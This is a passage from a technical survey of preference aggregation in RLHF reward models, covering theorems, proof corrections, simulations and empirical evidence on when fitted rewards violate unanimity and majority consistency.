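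The reversal in the theorem can be very small. With $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $p=2/3$, $c$ leads $c'$ by about 0.005. In the idealised version of RLHF described earlier, with $\beta=20$, this would make $c$ about 10% more likely than $c'$ if both started out equally likely. The theorem therefore shows that violations exist for many losses, but gives little information about their size. They can be much larger. In the five-response example, O leads E by 0.345, which would make O about a thousand times as likely as E under the same assumptions.

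### An error in the proof

Nasipuri and colleagues note that Ge and colleagues' proof contains an incorrect value of $\theta$, which can be corrected. The mistake appears to be in the weights for the larger group. Ge and colleagues offer $(1,1)$ for the ranking $a, a', b, b', c', c$. But the reward of $c'$ under these weights is

$$-\varepsilon+\delta\varepsilon=-(1-\delta)\,\varepsilon,$$

which is negative whenever $\delta$ is below 1. Ge and colleagues give it as $(1-\delta)\,\varepsilon$, without the minus sign. A voter with weights $(1,1)$ would therefore rank $c'$ last, and the preference for $c'$ over $c$ would not be unanimous.

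Changing the weights to $(1, 2/\delta)$ repairs the proof. The rewards become

| Response | Reward |
|---|---|
| a | $2+2/\delta$ |
| a′ | $2-\varepsilon+2/\delta$ |
| b | $1+2/\delta$ |
| b′ | $1-\varepsilon+2/\delta$ |
| c′ | $\varepsilon$ |
| c | 0 |

which are in the required order for any $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1. With $\delta=1/2$, for example, the weights are $(1,4)$. The smaller group's weights of $(-1,0)$ were already correct. Nothing else in the proof changes, because the fit depends only on the voters' rankings, and the weights are needed only to show that those rankings are realizable.

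Another option is to keep the weights $(1,1)$ and choose $\delta$ above 1. This works for the Bradley–Terry loss and other strictly convex losses, because their core optimum has $\theta_2=0$, so $\delta$ does not affect the fitted order of $c$ and $c'$. A loss that is only weakly convex can have several optima, some with a positive $\theta_2$, and a large $\delta$ could then put $c'$ above $c$. Ge and colleagues choose a small $\delta$ to rule this out, so changing the voters' weights is the more general fix.

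### A simulation with sampled labels

Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, tested the construction with a finite number of noisy labels. He set $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $\delta=2$, explaining that weights of $(1,1)$ require $\delta$ above 1. Sixty percent of the simulated voters belonged to the larger group. He varied the number of labels per pair from 5 to 2,000 and ran 30 random repetitions at each label count.

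The linear Bradley–Terry fit violated the axioms more often as the number of labels grew. At 2,000 labels per pair, it violated both unanimity and majority consistency in all 30 repetitions. The theorem predicts this for these rankings. The best weights are about $(0.27, 0)$, which puts $c'$ below $c$ by about 0.003. With few labels, random error in the weights can put $c'$ first, but this becomes less likely as the data grow.

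The noise especially affects the unanimous pair. Voters in both groups value $c'$ only 0.01 more than $c$, so at Rawat's noise scale of 50 they choose $c'$ with probability $\sigma(0.5)\approx 0.62$, and their labels are not unanimous even though their underlying preferences are. Noise-free labels would not have helped the fit, since the theorem already assumes them.

Rawat also ran the voting rule that Ge and colleagues propose as an alternative. It never violated unanimity, and it always satisfied majority consistency with 100 or more labels per pair. The unanimity result is unsurprising because the rule enforces unanimous preferences directly. The rule could hardly have identified the unanimous pair from such noisy labels, so the simulation presumably supplied that information. The simulation confirms the theorem for one artificial case but cannot show how often real data cause such violations.

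Satisfying the axioms did not change the top response either. At 2,000 labels per pair, both methods usually ranked $a$ first, and the smaller group valued the top response at −2 in both cases. Rawat therefore describes the result as a difference in axioms, not a gain for the worse-off group.

### Fitting majority labels

Replacing the votes on each pair with a single majority label can restore both unanimity and majority consistency when each response can be scored independently. With linear rewards, it restores only majority consistency.

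Ge and colleagues prove that if some weights reproduce every majority preference, fitting to the majority labels chooses the majority ranking. The result holds for any nondecreasing loss $\ell$ that falls below $\ell(0)$ somewhere. Multiplying those weights by a large number makes all the reward gaps large and brings the loss on every label as close as desired to its lowest possible value. Any other ranking contradicts at least one majority label. The loss on that label is at least $\ell(0)$, which keeps the total loss above its minimum by at least $\ell(0)$ minus the lowest value of $\ell$.

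Ge and colleagues show that every rule that produces a linear reward from the majority directions alone can still violate unanimity. They extend the seven-response example to nine responses with four features. Eight of the responses have a value of 1 or −1 on a single feature, and the ninth, $c^*$, has 1/5 on all four. Again $c^*$ wins every majority vote, but a linear reward must rank some other response above it.

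Whichever response the rule places above $c^*$, Ge and colleagues can find five voters who produce the same majorities but all prefer $c^*$ to that response. Each voter ranks $c^*$ second, behind one of the four responses with a value of 1. For example, let $c_1,\dots,c_4$ be these four responses and suppose the rule places $c_2$ above $c^*$. The voters could then rank the responses as follows.

| Voters | Order of the top five |
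|---|---|
| 2 | $c_1, c^*, c_2, c_3, c_4$ |
| 2 | $c_3, c^*, c_2, c_4, c_1$ |
| 1 | $c_4, c^*, c_1, c_2, c_3$ |

Nobody ranks $c_2$ first, so everybody prefers $c^*$ to it. If the rule had placed $c_3$ above $c^*$, a different group of five voters with the same majorities would all prefer $c^*$ to $c_3$. A rule that uses only the winner of each majority vote cannot distinguish these groups, so it must violate unanimity for at least one of them. Each voter's ranking is realizable in all these cases, so the voters' preferences do not cause the violation.

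A rule that uses the sizes of the majorities can also violate unanimity. The Kemeny rule chooses the ranking with the fewest pairwise disagreements with the voters, and it satisfies unanimity when it can choose any ranking. Ge and colleagues report that it loses this property when it is limited to rankings that a linear reward can produce. The Kemeny rule counts each disagreement once, however large the reward gap, so limiting the influence of large gaps does not guarantee unanimity.

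### A rule that satisfies both axioms

The rule that Ge and colleagues propose treats unanimity as a constraint. Leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality starts from each response's Copeland score (its number of majority wins). It then fills the ranking from the top:

1. Consider only the rankings that a linear reward can produce and that respect every unanimous preference.
2. Put first the response with the highest Copeland score that can come first in one of these rankings.
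3. Fill each later position in the same way, keeping the earlier positions fixed.

A linear program checks whether a response can take a given position, so ranking $m$ responses takes at most on the order of $m^2$ linear programs. In the five-response example, the Copeland scores are 4 for F, 3 for B, 2 for A, 1 for E and 0 for O. The weights $(1, 0.5)$ produce this order, so the rule returns F, B, A, E, O and places E above O.

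Unanimity holds by construction. Majority consistency also holds, since a realizable majority ranking equals the Copeland ranking and never contradicts a unanimous preference. Ge and colleagues also prove that a response that more than half of the voters rank first comes first, and that moving the winning response up in a voter's ranking never makes it lose.

The rule needs only the unanimous preferences and majority directions, not complete rankings. Ge and colleagues suggest estimating these from a sample of comparisons, or fitting a separate linear reward to each voter's labels and using the resulting rankings. Majority directions are fairly easy to estimate this way, but unanimity is harder because a single dissenter whom the developer did not ask would remove the constraint.

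The rule also determines only the order of the rewards. In the five-response example, the weights $(1, 0.5)$ and $(0.022, 0.011)$ are equally acceptable, but F leads O by 100 with the first set and by 2.2 with the second. Since reinforcement learning responds to the size of reward gaps, a developer would have to choose the scale in some other way. The Bradley–Terry fit at least bases its gaps on the voters' shares, even when it puts the responses in the wrong order.

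The guarantee depends on Ge and colleagues' assumption that every voter's ranking is realizable, which gives the rule at least one ranking to choose from. If no linear reward satisfies all the unanimous preferences, the rule cannot fill even the first position and returns nothing. Nasipuri and colleagues object that a developer cannot test the assumption without collecting complete rankings.

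## Polynomial and neural reward models

Linear rewards can reverse a unanimous preference even when every voter judges every pair. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that more flexible rewards can still fail, including polynomials of any fixed degree and neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width. But if the set of responses is fixed before the model is chosen, a flexible enough reward can fit it.

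### Polynomials of a fixed degree

A quadratic reward in two features $x$ and $y$ is a weighted sum of $x$, $y$, $x^2$, $xy$ and $y^2$, so it is a linear reward with five features instead of two. It can give any scores to six responses unless they lie on a common conic, such as a circle or a pair of lines. A polynomial of degree $d$ in $x$ and $y$ has $d(d+3)/2$ such terms. Ge and colleagues' counterexample for linear rewards does not apply directly, because they place responses freely in feature space, whereas here $x^2$ is determined by $x$.

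Hollender and Kraiczy show that for every polynomial degree $d$, three voters and $d(d+1)+2$ responses with two features, $x$ and $y$, are enough to violate both unanimity and majority consistency. Two of the voters care only about $x$ and the third cares only about $y$, so no voter dislikes either feature. The theorem covers every loss that is strictly convex, bounded below and increasing at zero, which includes the Bradley–Terry loss but not the hinge loss.

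The construction starts with a response $p$ at $(0,0)$ and a close copy $p'$ at $(\delta,\delta)$. All three voters prefer $p'$ to $p$ because it has more of both features. The other $n=d(d+1)$ responses, $c_1,\dots,c_n$, increase in $x$ and decrease in $y$. Two voters therefore rank $c_n$ first, and the third ranks it last. The preference for $p'$ over $p$ is the only unanimous one.

To find the exact positions, suppose first that $p$ and $p'$ have to tie but that all scores are otherwise free. Because the loss is strictly convex, there is exactly one best set of scores with $p$ at zero. The others rise along the list, $0<t_1<t_2<\dots<t_n$, as the majority wants. With the Bradley–Terry loss and $d=2$, they are about 0.27, 0.44, 0.62, 0.79, 0.97 and 1.16. Hollender and Kraiczy then put $c_i$ at the point where $-x-y=t_i$ on one of $d$ parallel lines:

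$$y=-2x+j,\qquad c_i=(t_i+j,\;-2t_i-j),\qquad j=1,\dots,d.$$

The first $d+1$ responses go on the first line, the next $d+1$ on the second, and so on. In the quadratic case, each of the two lines has three responses, and $c_1$ is at about $(1.27,-1.54)$.

If $\delta=0$, the reward $-x-y$ gives every response its best score, so no polynomial can have a lower loss. It is also the only optimal polynomial of degree at most $d$, apart from an added constant. Any other would give the same scores, so their difference would be zero at $p$ and at every $c_i$. Along each line, the difference is a polynomial in one variable of degree at most $d$ with $d+1$ zeros, so it is zero on the whole line. A polynomial of degree at most $d$ that is zero on $d$ parallel lines must be a constant times the product of one linear factor per line. The difference is also zero at $p$, which is on none of the lines, so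 the constant is zero.

Now let $\delta$ be slightly above zero. By Berge's theorem, which Ge and colleagues also used, the best polynomial stays near $-x-y$, and no polynomial far away can do better because the loss is convex in the coefficients. The reward still falls in both $x$ and $y$ near $p$, so $p'$ scores lower than $p$ by about $2\delta$. This violates unanimity. It also violates majority consistency, because the two voters who care about $x$ form a majority and the reward $r=x$ would reproduce their ranking.

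Hollender and Kraiczy interpret voters as principles, which helps explain the result. Let $x$ be helpfulness, with two thirds of the weight, and $y$ harmlessness, with one third. Along the list, each response is more helpful than the one before, but its harmlessness falls by more than its helpfulness rises. The majority prefers the more helpful responses, and a reward that decreases with both features fits those preferences best. The model therefore gives $p'$ a lower reward than $p$ because $p'$ is slightly more helpful and slightly more harmless.

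The formula gives 4 responses for linear rewards, 8 for quadratics and 14 for cubics. The proof of uniqueness still works with fewer responses if the first line has $d+1$, the second $d$, and so on down to two on the last, because each factor lowers the degree of the remaining polynomial. The totals are then 4, 7 and 11, each one more than the number of responses that such a polynomial can normally score arbitrarily.

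These reversals can be very small. In the four-response case with the Bradley–Terry loss, $p$ leads only while $\delta$ is below about 0.013, and its lead never exceeds about 0.007. At $\beta=20$ in the idealised version of RLHF, a lead of that size would make $p$ at most about 15% more likely than $p'$ if the two started out equally likely. Rescaling the features would change the threshold for $\delta$ but not the size of the lead.

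### Larger classes can do better or worse

The five-response profile from the linear case, where ten voters all prefer E to O, shows how the result can change as the reward class grows. E is at $(0,1)$, and the others are on the $x$-axis, with O at 0, A at 1, B at 2 and F at 100. Each class in the table contains all the rewards in the class above it.

| Rewards allowed | Score of E minus score of O |
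|---|---|
| Multiples of $x+0.5y$ | 0.011 |
| Weighted sums of $x$ and $y$ | −0.345 |
| Quadratics in $x$ and $y$ | 1.16 |
| Free scores | about 1.5 |

A reward model with the single feature $x+0.5y$ uses the weights of the nine-voter majority, so it ranks E above O whenever the feature's coefficient is positive. Giving $x$ and $y$ separate weights lowers the loss, but the model then ranks O above E, which violates the unanimous preference. Quadratic models and models that score each option independently rank E above O again.

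The first step, from multiples of $x+0.5y$ to separate weights on $x$ and $y$, can also remove a unanimity violation. Suppose a single voter ranks the responses F, B, A, O, E. No multiple of $x+0.5y$ produces this ranking, because a positive multiple puts E above O and a negative one puts F last. The separate weights $(1,-0.5)$ do produce it. The Bradley–Terry fit then has no finite optimum, but its order is right, since the loss can approach zero only if every pair is in the voter's order. Adding features can therefore remove unanimity violations for some profiles and create them for others.

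A quadratic reward model handles the five-response profile correctly but fails when we add a sixth response, G, at $(-100,0)$, which the nine voters rank last and the tenth ranks first. The quadratic has to give suitable scores to F and G on opposite sides, which leaves it almost straight along the $x$-axis. O, A and B end up only about 0.02 apart. All ten voters prefer E to O, but only the tenth prefers it to A or B, so E wins just 12 of its 30 comparisons with those three. The fit therefore puts E below all three, about 0.31 below O.

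The same idea works for higher degrees. Each additional degree needs one more distant response on the $x$-axis, so $d+4$ responses and ten voters are enough if the distant responses are far enough away and well separated. The failure therefore doesn't depend on the near-identical responses and tiny reward gaps in Hollender and Kraiczy's proof.

In the paper's construction, allowing polynomials up to degree $d$ does not help, because the best polynomial is already linear when $\delta=0$. If $\delta$ is small enough, a profile built to make degree-10 polynomials fail also makes polynomials of every lower degree fail.

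### Networks with one hidden layer

Hollender and Kraiczy's second theorem concerns a simple neural network with $w$ hidden units:

$$f(x,y)=\beta+\sum_{i=1}^{w}\alpha_i\max(0,\;a_ix+b_iy+\eta_i).$$

These are called ReLU units. Each is zero on one side of a line, its hinge, and rises or falls at a constant rate on the other. The $w$ hinges divide the plane into at most

$$R=1+w+\frac{w(w-1)}{2}$$

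regions, and the reward is linear within each region. Two units give at most 4 regions and three give at most 7.

The proof again uses a close pair, $p$ and $p'$, and scores that are optimal when the two have to tie. The difficulty is that two networks can give the same scores to all the responses and still differ in between, so one optimal network might rank $p'$ above $p$ while another does the opposite. Hollender and Kraiczy rule this out by using many more responses. They place one response, $o$, at the origin and arrange the others, apart from the close pair, in $w$ blocks of $3R$ responses each. The total is

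$$3wR+3,$$

or 27 responses for two units and 66 for three. There are again three voters, two who care about $x$ and one who cares about $y$.

The positions are chosen so that one network, $z$, gives every response its best score. The network's reward depends only on $x+y$ and rises as $x+y$ falls, at rate 1 in the first block, $M$ in the second, $M^2$ in the third, and so on, for some $M>1$. These constraints still allow $x$ to rise and $y$ to fall from block to block, with no three responses on a common line.

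Any other optimal network must give the same scores as $z$, up to a constant. Each block has $3R$ responses and the network has at most $R$ regions, so at least one region contains three responses from that block. Three points that are not on a line determine a linear function, so the network must have the same slopes as $z$ somewhere in every block.

In any region, the network's slopes in $x$ and $y$ are the sums of the slopes of the units active there. With two units, the active units can be the first, the second, or both. The network has to produce the slopes $(-1,-1)$ and $(-M,-M)$ from two of these combinations, which is possible only if each unit has equal slopes in $x$ and $y$. Hollender and Kraiczy prove the same for $w$ units, for all but a finite number of values of $M$, which they avoid. All the hinges must therefore be parallel, as in $z$.

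The changes of slope between blocks use $w-1$ of the hinges, which leaves at most one for the stretch between the first block and $o$, where $p$ lies. A single bend there would make the network miss the required score at $o$, so every optimal network is linear on this stretch and falls at rate 1 as $x+y$ rises. The copy $p'$ is at $p+\delta(1,2)$, which all three voters prefer to $p$. Its reward under $z$ is $3\delta$ lower than that of $p$, and for small enough $\delta$ every optimal network ranks it below $p$.

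Hollender and Kraiczy claim only a unanimity violation for networks and do not say why they leave out majorities. Their argument for polynomials seems to carry over to networks. The two voters who care about $x$ are again a majority, and no response has a negative $x$, so a single unit $\max(0,x)$ reproduces these voters' ranking. Every optimal network contradicts the majority's ranking of $p$ and $p'$.

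### Limits on the parameters

The network theorem requires all parameters to lie between $-W$ and $W$ for some finite $W$. For polynomials, convexity guaranteed that a best fit existed and stayed close to the original one when $p'$ moved, but a network's loss is not convex in its parameters. Without a limit, two hinges could move together while their weights grew in opposite directions, producing an ever steeper step, and there might be no best network. Hollender and Kraiczy set $W$ large enough to allow $z$. Since $z$ already matches the best scores when $p$ and $p'$ tie, a larger limit could not improve that fit.

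Limits on a model's weights can also cause violations by themselves. Hollender and Kraiczy give an example with one voter and a linear reward whose weight vector must have length 1. Let the voter's weights be $(0.5,1)$ and the responses be $a=(1,0)$, $b=(0,0)$ and $c=(-0.1,0.1)$. The voter ranks them $a, c, b$. Response $a$ is much farther from $b$ and $c$ than they are from each other, and it differs from them mainly in the first feature, so the fit puts almost all the weight on that feature. The best weights are about $(0.998,0.055)$, which put $b$ above $c$ by 0.09. Without the limit, the fit would use a longer weight vector and order all three pairs correctly.

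Hollender and Kraiczy conjecture, but have not proved, that their results extend to networks of any fixed depth and width that use frozen features, and to transformers, the networks behind current language models, again with suitable limits on the parameters.

A small example supports the conjecture for deep networks with the Bradley–Terry loss. In this example, O is at $(0,0)$, A at $(\varepsilon,0)$, B at $(2\varepsilon,0)$ and E at $(0,1)$. Nine voters have weights $(1,\varepsilon/2)$ and a tenth has weights $(-1,\varepsilon/2)$. All ten prefer E to O, and they disagree about every other pair.

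If the depth, width and parameters all have fixed limits, so does the steepness of the reward. For small enough $\varepsilon$, the network must therefore give O, A and B almost the same score. E again wins 12 of its 30 comparisons with these three, so its best-fitting score is about $\ln(18/12)\approx 0.41$ below theirs. A network can produce this gap using only $y$, so every optimal network ranks O above E, however deep it is.

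This reversal is large but depends entirely on the limit. If $\varepsilon$ stays fixed and the limit rises, a steep enough network can separate O, A and B and put E back above O. The conjecture remains open in the more interesting case where the limit is not the cause, as in Hollender and Kraiczy's theorem for one hidden layer.

### Whether the model or the responses come first

Both theorems fix the class of rewards first and then construct responses on which it fails. If $m$ distinct responses are fixed first instead, a polynomial of degree $m-1$ can assign them any scores, and so can a network with one hidden layer of $m-1$ units if its parameters are large enough.

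To show this for networks, we choose a direction in feature space along which all the responses have different positions. We set $\beta$ to the score of the first response and put a hinge at every response except the last. Each hinge changes the slope so that the reward reaches the required score at the next response. Polynomials can match the same scores along this direction by interpolation.

The model can then reproduce the best free scores exactly, so unanimity holds again if every voter has ranked all the responses. For example, a network with 26 units can fit any scores on the 27 responses on which a two-unit network fails. But Hollender and Kraiczy's formula gives 27,459 responses on which a 26-unit network fails. The outcome therefore depends on whether the developer chooses the network size after the responses are fixed, or an adversary chooses the responses after the network size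 is fixed.

The constructions become very large for networks of practical size. For a hidden layer of 512 units, the construction uses about 202 million responses, with every voter judging every pair. Far fewer might be enough, since the proof was chosen for convenience and doesn't look for the smallest example. Still, the theorem gives no reason to think that a network of that size must fail on a dataset of a few thousand responses.

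Being able to fit any scores also has a drawback, because the minimum gap of $4/m$ for a unanimous pair (about 0.15 for 27 responses) then applies even if the two responses have almost identical features. The reward would have to change very steeply between them, which penalties on large weights discourage.

The guarantee also requires complete comparisons, as it does for a table of free scores. The fitted scores don't determine the scores of responses outside the training data, because many networks that give the training responses the same scores will score other responses differently.

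### Evidence from trained reward models

The theorems are about exact optima, which training seldom reaches. A model that stops short of the optimum could rank the close pair in either order. Developers also usually train the features along with the final layer, and *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) examines the consequences of doing so. How often violations occur in large trained networks is therefore an empirical question.

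Responses to the same prompt are often similar, like the close pairs in the proofs. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) reports similar results for random pairs and for pairs of similar responses, and infers that random pairs are often highly similar in practice. Halpern and colleagues explain that a language model tends to produce the same few answers with different wording, order or length.

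But people are unlikely to agree unanimously about such pairs. Halpern and colleagues expect only minor, idiosyncratic preferences between near-duplicates. Even one person's preference may change when the difference is small. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days. Where they had originally called one response slightly better, they preferred it again in 17 of 29 cases (59%), compared with 34 of 46 (74%) in the remaining comparisons. These samples are small, but they suggest that human annotators would rarely be unanimous about nearly identical responses.

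Trained reward models disagree with people on many pairs of answers. *DualEval* (2026) compared two such models with human votes from an arena, a website where users choose between the answers of two AI models. It excluded ties.

| Domain | Pairs | Proprietary reward model | Public reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 195 | 73.9% | 57.3% |
| Mathematics | 120 | 87.5% | 70.8% |
| Miscellaneous | 200 | 71.5% | 65.5% |
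| Generic | 376 | 74.2% | 59.6% |

Over all 891 pairs, the proprietary model agreed with the human choice about 75% of the time and the public model about 62%. These figures do not measure violations of unanimity, because an arena vote typically comes from one user, and other people might have preferred the response that the reward model scored higher. Both models scored the same pairs, so the gap between them shows that agreement with the human choice depends heavily on which reward model is used.

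Small changes in wording can also change a reward model's ranking. *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark that covers 24 model configurations with 7 to 685 billion parameters, measures whether rankings stay the same across paraphrases. It reports this separately from accuracy, because a model can identify the best response and still rank the responses inconsistently when the wording changes. If a paraphrase changes the model's ranking but no voter's preferences, at least one of the two rankings may violate unanimity. Inconsistency alone does not prove a violation, because the voters may disagree about the responses whose order changes.

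A more direct approach is to group pairs by how much their annotators agree. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) does this for Bradley–Terry reward models trained on aggregated labels from two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. For each level of agreement, it plots the models' predicted probability that the chosen response beats the rejected one. When all the annotators of a pair chose the same response, a prediction below one half reverses a unanimous preference, at least among those annotators.

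Few datasets allow this kind of test. *Whose Gold?* (2026) notes that preference datasets with several annotators per item seldom keep the individual labels. PRISM has only one participant per conversation, so no two people judge the same item. In MultiPref, two pools of annotators judged the same items, and both pools were internally unanimous on 2,885 of them (27.6%). All annotators agreed on at most that share, because the two pools could be unanimous in opposite directions.

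Nobody seems to have published a direct count of reversed unanimous pairs for a large trained reward model. Nasipuri and colleagues count them for linear rewards and leave nonlinear ones to future work. A natural first count would use the MultiPref items on which both pools chose the same response. A network might reverse a pair because the pair was missing from its training data or because it had not yet fit the pair. To test whether the reward class was responsible instead, a researcher could train networks of several sizes on the same complete comparisons until the loss stopped falling, and count the reversals at each size.

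## Linear rewards trained on evenly spread comparisons

Enlarging the reward class does not reliably restore unanimity, so Hollender and Kraiczy also try keeping the reward linear and changing the comparisons. They prove that this restores unanimity if the comparisons point equally often in every direction of feature space and all have the same length. No real dataset meets these conditions, but the proof shows which properties of the data matter.

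### Direction and length

A comparison between $a$ and $b$ enters a linear fit only through the difference of their features, $z=x_a-x_b$, because the reward gap is $\theta\cdot z$. Let $z=Lu$, where $L$ is the length of the difference and the unit vector $u$ is its direction. If a voter's preferences come from a linear reward with weights $v$, the voter prefers $a$ exactly when $v\cdot u>0$, so the preference depends on the difference only through its direction.

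The length $L$ of a comparison matters only in training. A label for $a$ over $b$ gives a gradient along $u$ of size $L\,\sigma(-L\,\theta\cdot u)$. If the model assigns two labels the same probability and one comparison is ten times as long, its gradient is ten times as large.

Hollender and Kraiczy's earlier example, with one voter and a weight vector of length 1, shows the consequences. The voter ranks $a=(1,0)$ first, $c=(-0.1,0.1)$ second and $b=(0,0)$ last, but the fit puts $b$ above $c$. With a small number $\delta$ in place of 0.1, the reward gaps that the voter wants to be positive are

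$$\theta_1,\qquad (1+\delta)\theta_1-\delta\theta_2,\qquad \delta(\theta_2-\theta_1).$$

As $\delta$ shrinks, the first two gaps approach $\theta_1$ and the third approaches zero. The loss then approaches $2\log(1+e^{-\theta_1})+\log 2$, which is smallest at $\theta=(1,0)$, where the third gap is negative. The table gives the losses for $\delta=0.1$, at the best weights and at the weights where $c$ and $b$ get equal reward.

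| Comparison | Length | Loss at (0.998, 0.055) | Loss at (0.707, 0.707) |
|---|---|---|---|
| a over b | 1.00 | 0.314 | 0.401 |
| a over c | 1.10 | 0.289 | 0.401 |
| c over b | 0.14 | 0.741 | 0.693 |
| Total | | 1.344 | 1.495 |

Because $\theta$ is limited, putting more weight on the second feature leaves less for the first. This shift gains 0.05 on the short comparison but loses 0.20 on the two long ones, so the fit puts nearly all the weight on the first feature.

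Disagreement between voters creates a similar budget without any explicit limit. If a share $p$ of voters prefers $a$, the average loss on the pair is, for small reward gaps $s=L\,\theta\cdot u$,

$$p\log(1+e^{-s})+(1-p)\log(1+e^{s})\;\approx\;\log 2-\left(p-\tfrac12\right)s+\tfrac18s^2.$$

The middle term rewards a gap in the majority's favour, and the last term penalises a large gap in either direction. Doubling $L$ doubles the middle term and quadruples the last. When disputed comparisons span the feature space, their penalties together limit every weight. This is how the distant response F limited the first weight to 0.022 in the earlier five-response profile.

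### Unanimity for pairs that nobody compared

A reward model mostly scores responses that no annotator has seen, so Hollender and Kraiczy extend unanimity from a list of responses to the whole feature space. Their axiom requires $\theta\cdot u>0$ for every direction $u$ with $v_i\cdot u>0$ for all voters $i$, even if the data contain no comparison in that direction.

If the voters agree on at least one direction, the axiom holds exactly when $\theta$ is a weighted sum of the voters' own weight vectors, with no negative weights and at least one positive weight. Any such sum is positive wherever all the voters' rewards are. Conversely, if $\theta$ is not such a sum, then by a separating-hyperplane argument there is a direction that every voter prefers and $\theta$ scores negatively. If the voters are principles such as helpfulness and harmlessness, the reward must be a mixture of the principles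 that gives none of them a negative weight.

This axiom is stricter than unanimity on a fixed list. In the five-response profile, the voters' weights are $(1,0.5)$ and $(-1,0.5)$, so the axiom requires $\theta_2\ge|\theta_1|/2$, with $\theta$ not zero. Weights of $(0.022,0.005)$ would correctly rank the list's only unanimous pair, E above O. But on a new pair whose features differ by $(-0.4,1)$, they would score the first response 0.004 lower than the second, even though all ten voters prefer the first.

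### Why uniform data restore unanimity

In the ideal setting, every direction appears equally often, every difference has length 1, and every voter labels every comparison. The total loss is then

$$\mathcal L(\theta)=\sum_i\int_{v_i\cdot u\ge0}\ell(-\theta\cdot u)\,du,$$

where the integral covers all the directions that voter $i$ prefers. Hollender and Kraiczy's Theorem 4 states that every minimiser satisfies unanimity over all directions, provided that at least two voters have different directions. The loss $\ell$ must be convex, nondecreasing, bounded below and differentiable with a positive slope at zero, as the Bradley–Terry loss is.

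The proof uses the fact that uniform data look the same after any rotation, so one voter's loss depends only on the length of $\theta$ and its angle to $v_i$. Turning $\theta$ towards $v_i$ without changing its length always lowers that loss, because it moves some directions that the voter prefers from the negative side of $\theta$ to the positive side. Each such move replaces a penalty $\ell(s)$ with a smaller penalty $\ell(-s)$.

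Now suppose that every voter prefers direction $u$ but $\theta\cdot u<0$. Consider the new weights

$$\theta'=(1+\eta)\,\theta+M\eta\,u,$$

with $\eta>0$ and $M$ large. For large enough $M$, the added multiple of $u$ increases $\theta'\cdot v_i$ for every voter. Because $\theta$ points away from $u$, the new vector is shorter than $\theta$ when $\eta$ is small, and it is longer when $\eta$ is large. For some value in between, the lengths are equal. At that value, $\theta$ has turned towards every voter at once, so every voter's loss has fallen and $\theta$ was not a minimiser.

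Two details complete the proof. All-zero weights cannot be optimal when the voters agree on some direction, because a small step in that direction lowers everyone's loss. A minimum exists because two voters with different directions disagree about some comparisons, which keeps the weights from growing without bound. With a single voter, the loss keeps falling as $\theta$ grows along $v_1$, so no minimum exists.

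For the Bradley–Terry loss there is a shortcut that also gives the answer explicitly. Since

$$\log(1+e^{-s})=-\frac s2+\log\!\left(2\cosh\frac s2\right),$$

and the second part is the same for $s$ and $-s$, integrating it over any half of the sphere gives a quantity $K$ that depends only on the length of $\theta$. By symmetry, the first part integrates to a multiple of $-\theta\cdot v_i$. With each $v_i$ scaled to length 1 and $n$ voters, the total is

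$$\mathcal L(\theta)=n\,K(\|\theta\|)-k\;\theta\cdot\sum_i v_i,$$

where $k>0$ is a constant. The best weights therefore point along the average of the voters' unit vectors, which is a sum without negative weights. For the ten voters of the five-response profile, this direction is $(1,0.625)$, which satisfies the requirement that the second weight be at least half the first. The formula also shows that two principles with nearly the same meaning count twice.

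### Majorities in the ideal setting

Linear rewards can violate majority consistency even when the comparisons are evenly spread. Hollender and Kraiczy's Theorem 5 uses two groups of voters, the larger with weights $(1,0)$ and the smaller with weights $(0,1)$. The larger group wins every vote, so the majority axiom, applied to all directions, requires $\theta$ to point exactly along $(1,0)$. When the groups are equal in size, the best weights lie on the diagonal by symmetry. The best weights change continuously with the groups' sizes, so a slight majority cannot move them all the way from the diagonal to $(1,0)$.

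By the averaging formula for the Bradley–Terry loss, a split of 51 to 49 gives weights that point along $(0.51,0.49)$, and the fitted reward agrees with the minority rather than the majority on 24% of all directions. With a split of 90 to 10, this falls to 3.5%.

Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that the axiom is desirable here, because it would make the reward swing from one group's direction to the other's when a single voter changes sides. They suggest that a compromise between the groups would suit many applications better. A compromise seems right for written principles, where few people would want a slight majority for helpfulness to make harmlessness irrelevant. It is less obviously right for a population of voters, since a 51% majority would lose about half of the comparisons on which the groups disagree.

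### Uniform directions with unequal lengths

The theorem still holds when comparisons vary in length, as long as every direction has the same mix of lengths. Hollender and Kraiczy show this by averaging the loss over the lengths, which gives another loss that meets the theorem's conditions.

Unanimity can fail if some directions have longer comparisons than others. In Proposition 1, directions are uniform in the plane, but the length in each direction is the distance from the centre of an ellipse to its edge. Two groups of voters have almost opposite weights and almost equal sizes. (Hollender and Kraiczy say that they used OpenAI's GPT-6 to complete the proof and verified it themselves.)

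Their proof needs only a slightly stretched ellipse, but a larger stretch makes the effect easier to see. Suppose vertical comparisons are twice as long as horizontal ones. Sixty percent of voters have weights along $(1,1)$, at an angle of 45°, and the rest have weights at 224°, one degree short of the opposite direction. The only directions both groups prefer are between 134° and 135°. The best Bradley–Terry weights are about $(0.28,0.24)$, which give a comparison in the middle of that range a reward gap of −0.04. If the lengths were equal, the gap would be positive.

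The earlier approximation explains the result. Vertical comparisons pull twice as hard on the second weight as horizontal ones do on the first, but their penalty is four times as strong, so the fit gives the second feature too little weight. The voters in this example agree about very few pairs, and the fit reverses their shared preference on all of them.

### Stretched data can be harmless

Uneven lengths and uneven directions can also cancel out. Take data that meet the theorem's conditions and stretch the feature space by an invertible matrix $A$, so that each difference $y$ becomes $z=Ay$. Then

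$$\theta\cdot z=(A^{\mathsf T}\theta)\cdot y,\qquad v_i\cdot z=(A^{\mathsf T}v_i)\cdot y.$$

Fitting $\theta$ to the stretched data is the same problem as fitting $A^{\mathsf T}\theta$ to the original data with voters $A^{\mathsf T}v_i$. Theorem 4 applies to that problem, and a unanimous preference remains unanimous when converted back to the stretched data. The guarantee therefore also covers responses spread evenly over an ellipse or ellipsoid of any elongation. In Proposition 1, the lengths follow an ellipse but the directions are still uniform, whereas stretching a circle would also have changed how often each direction appears.

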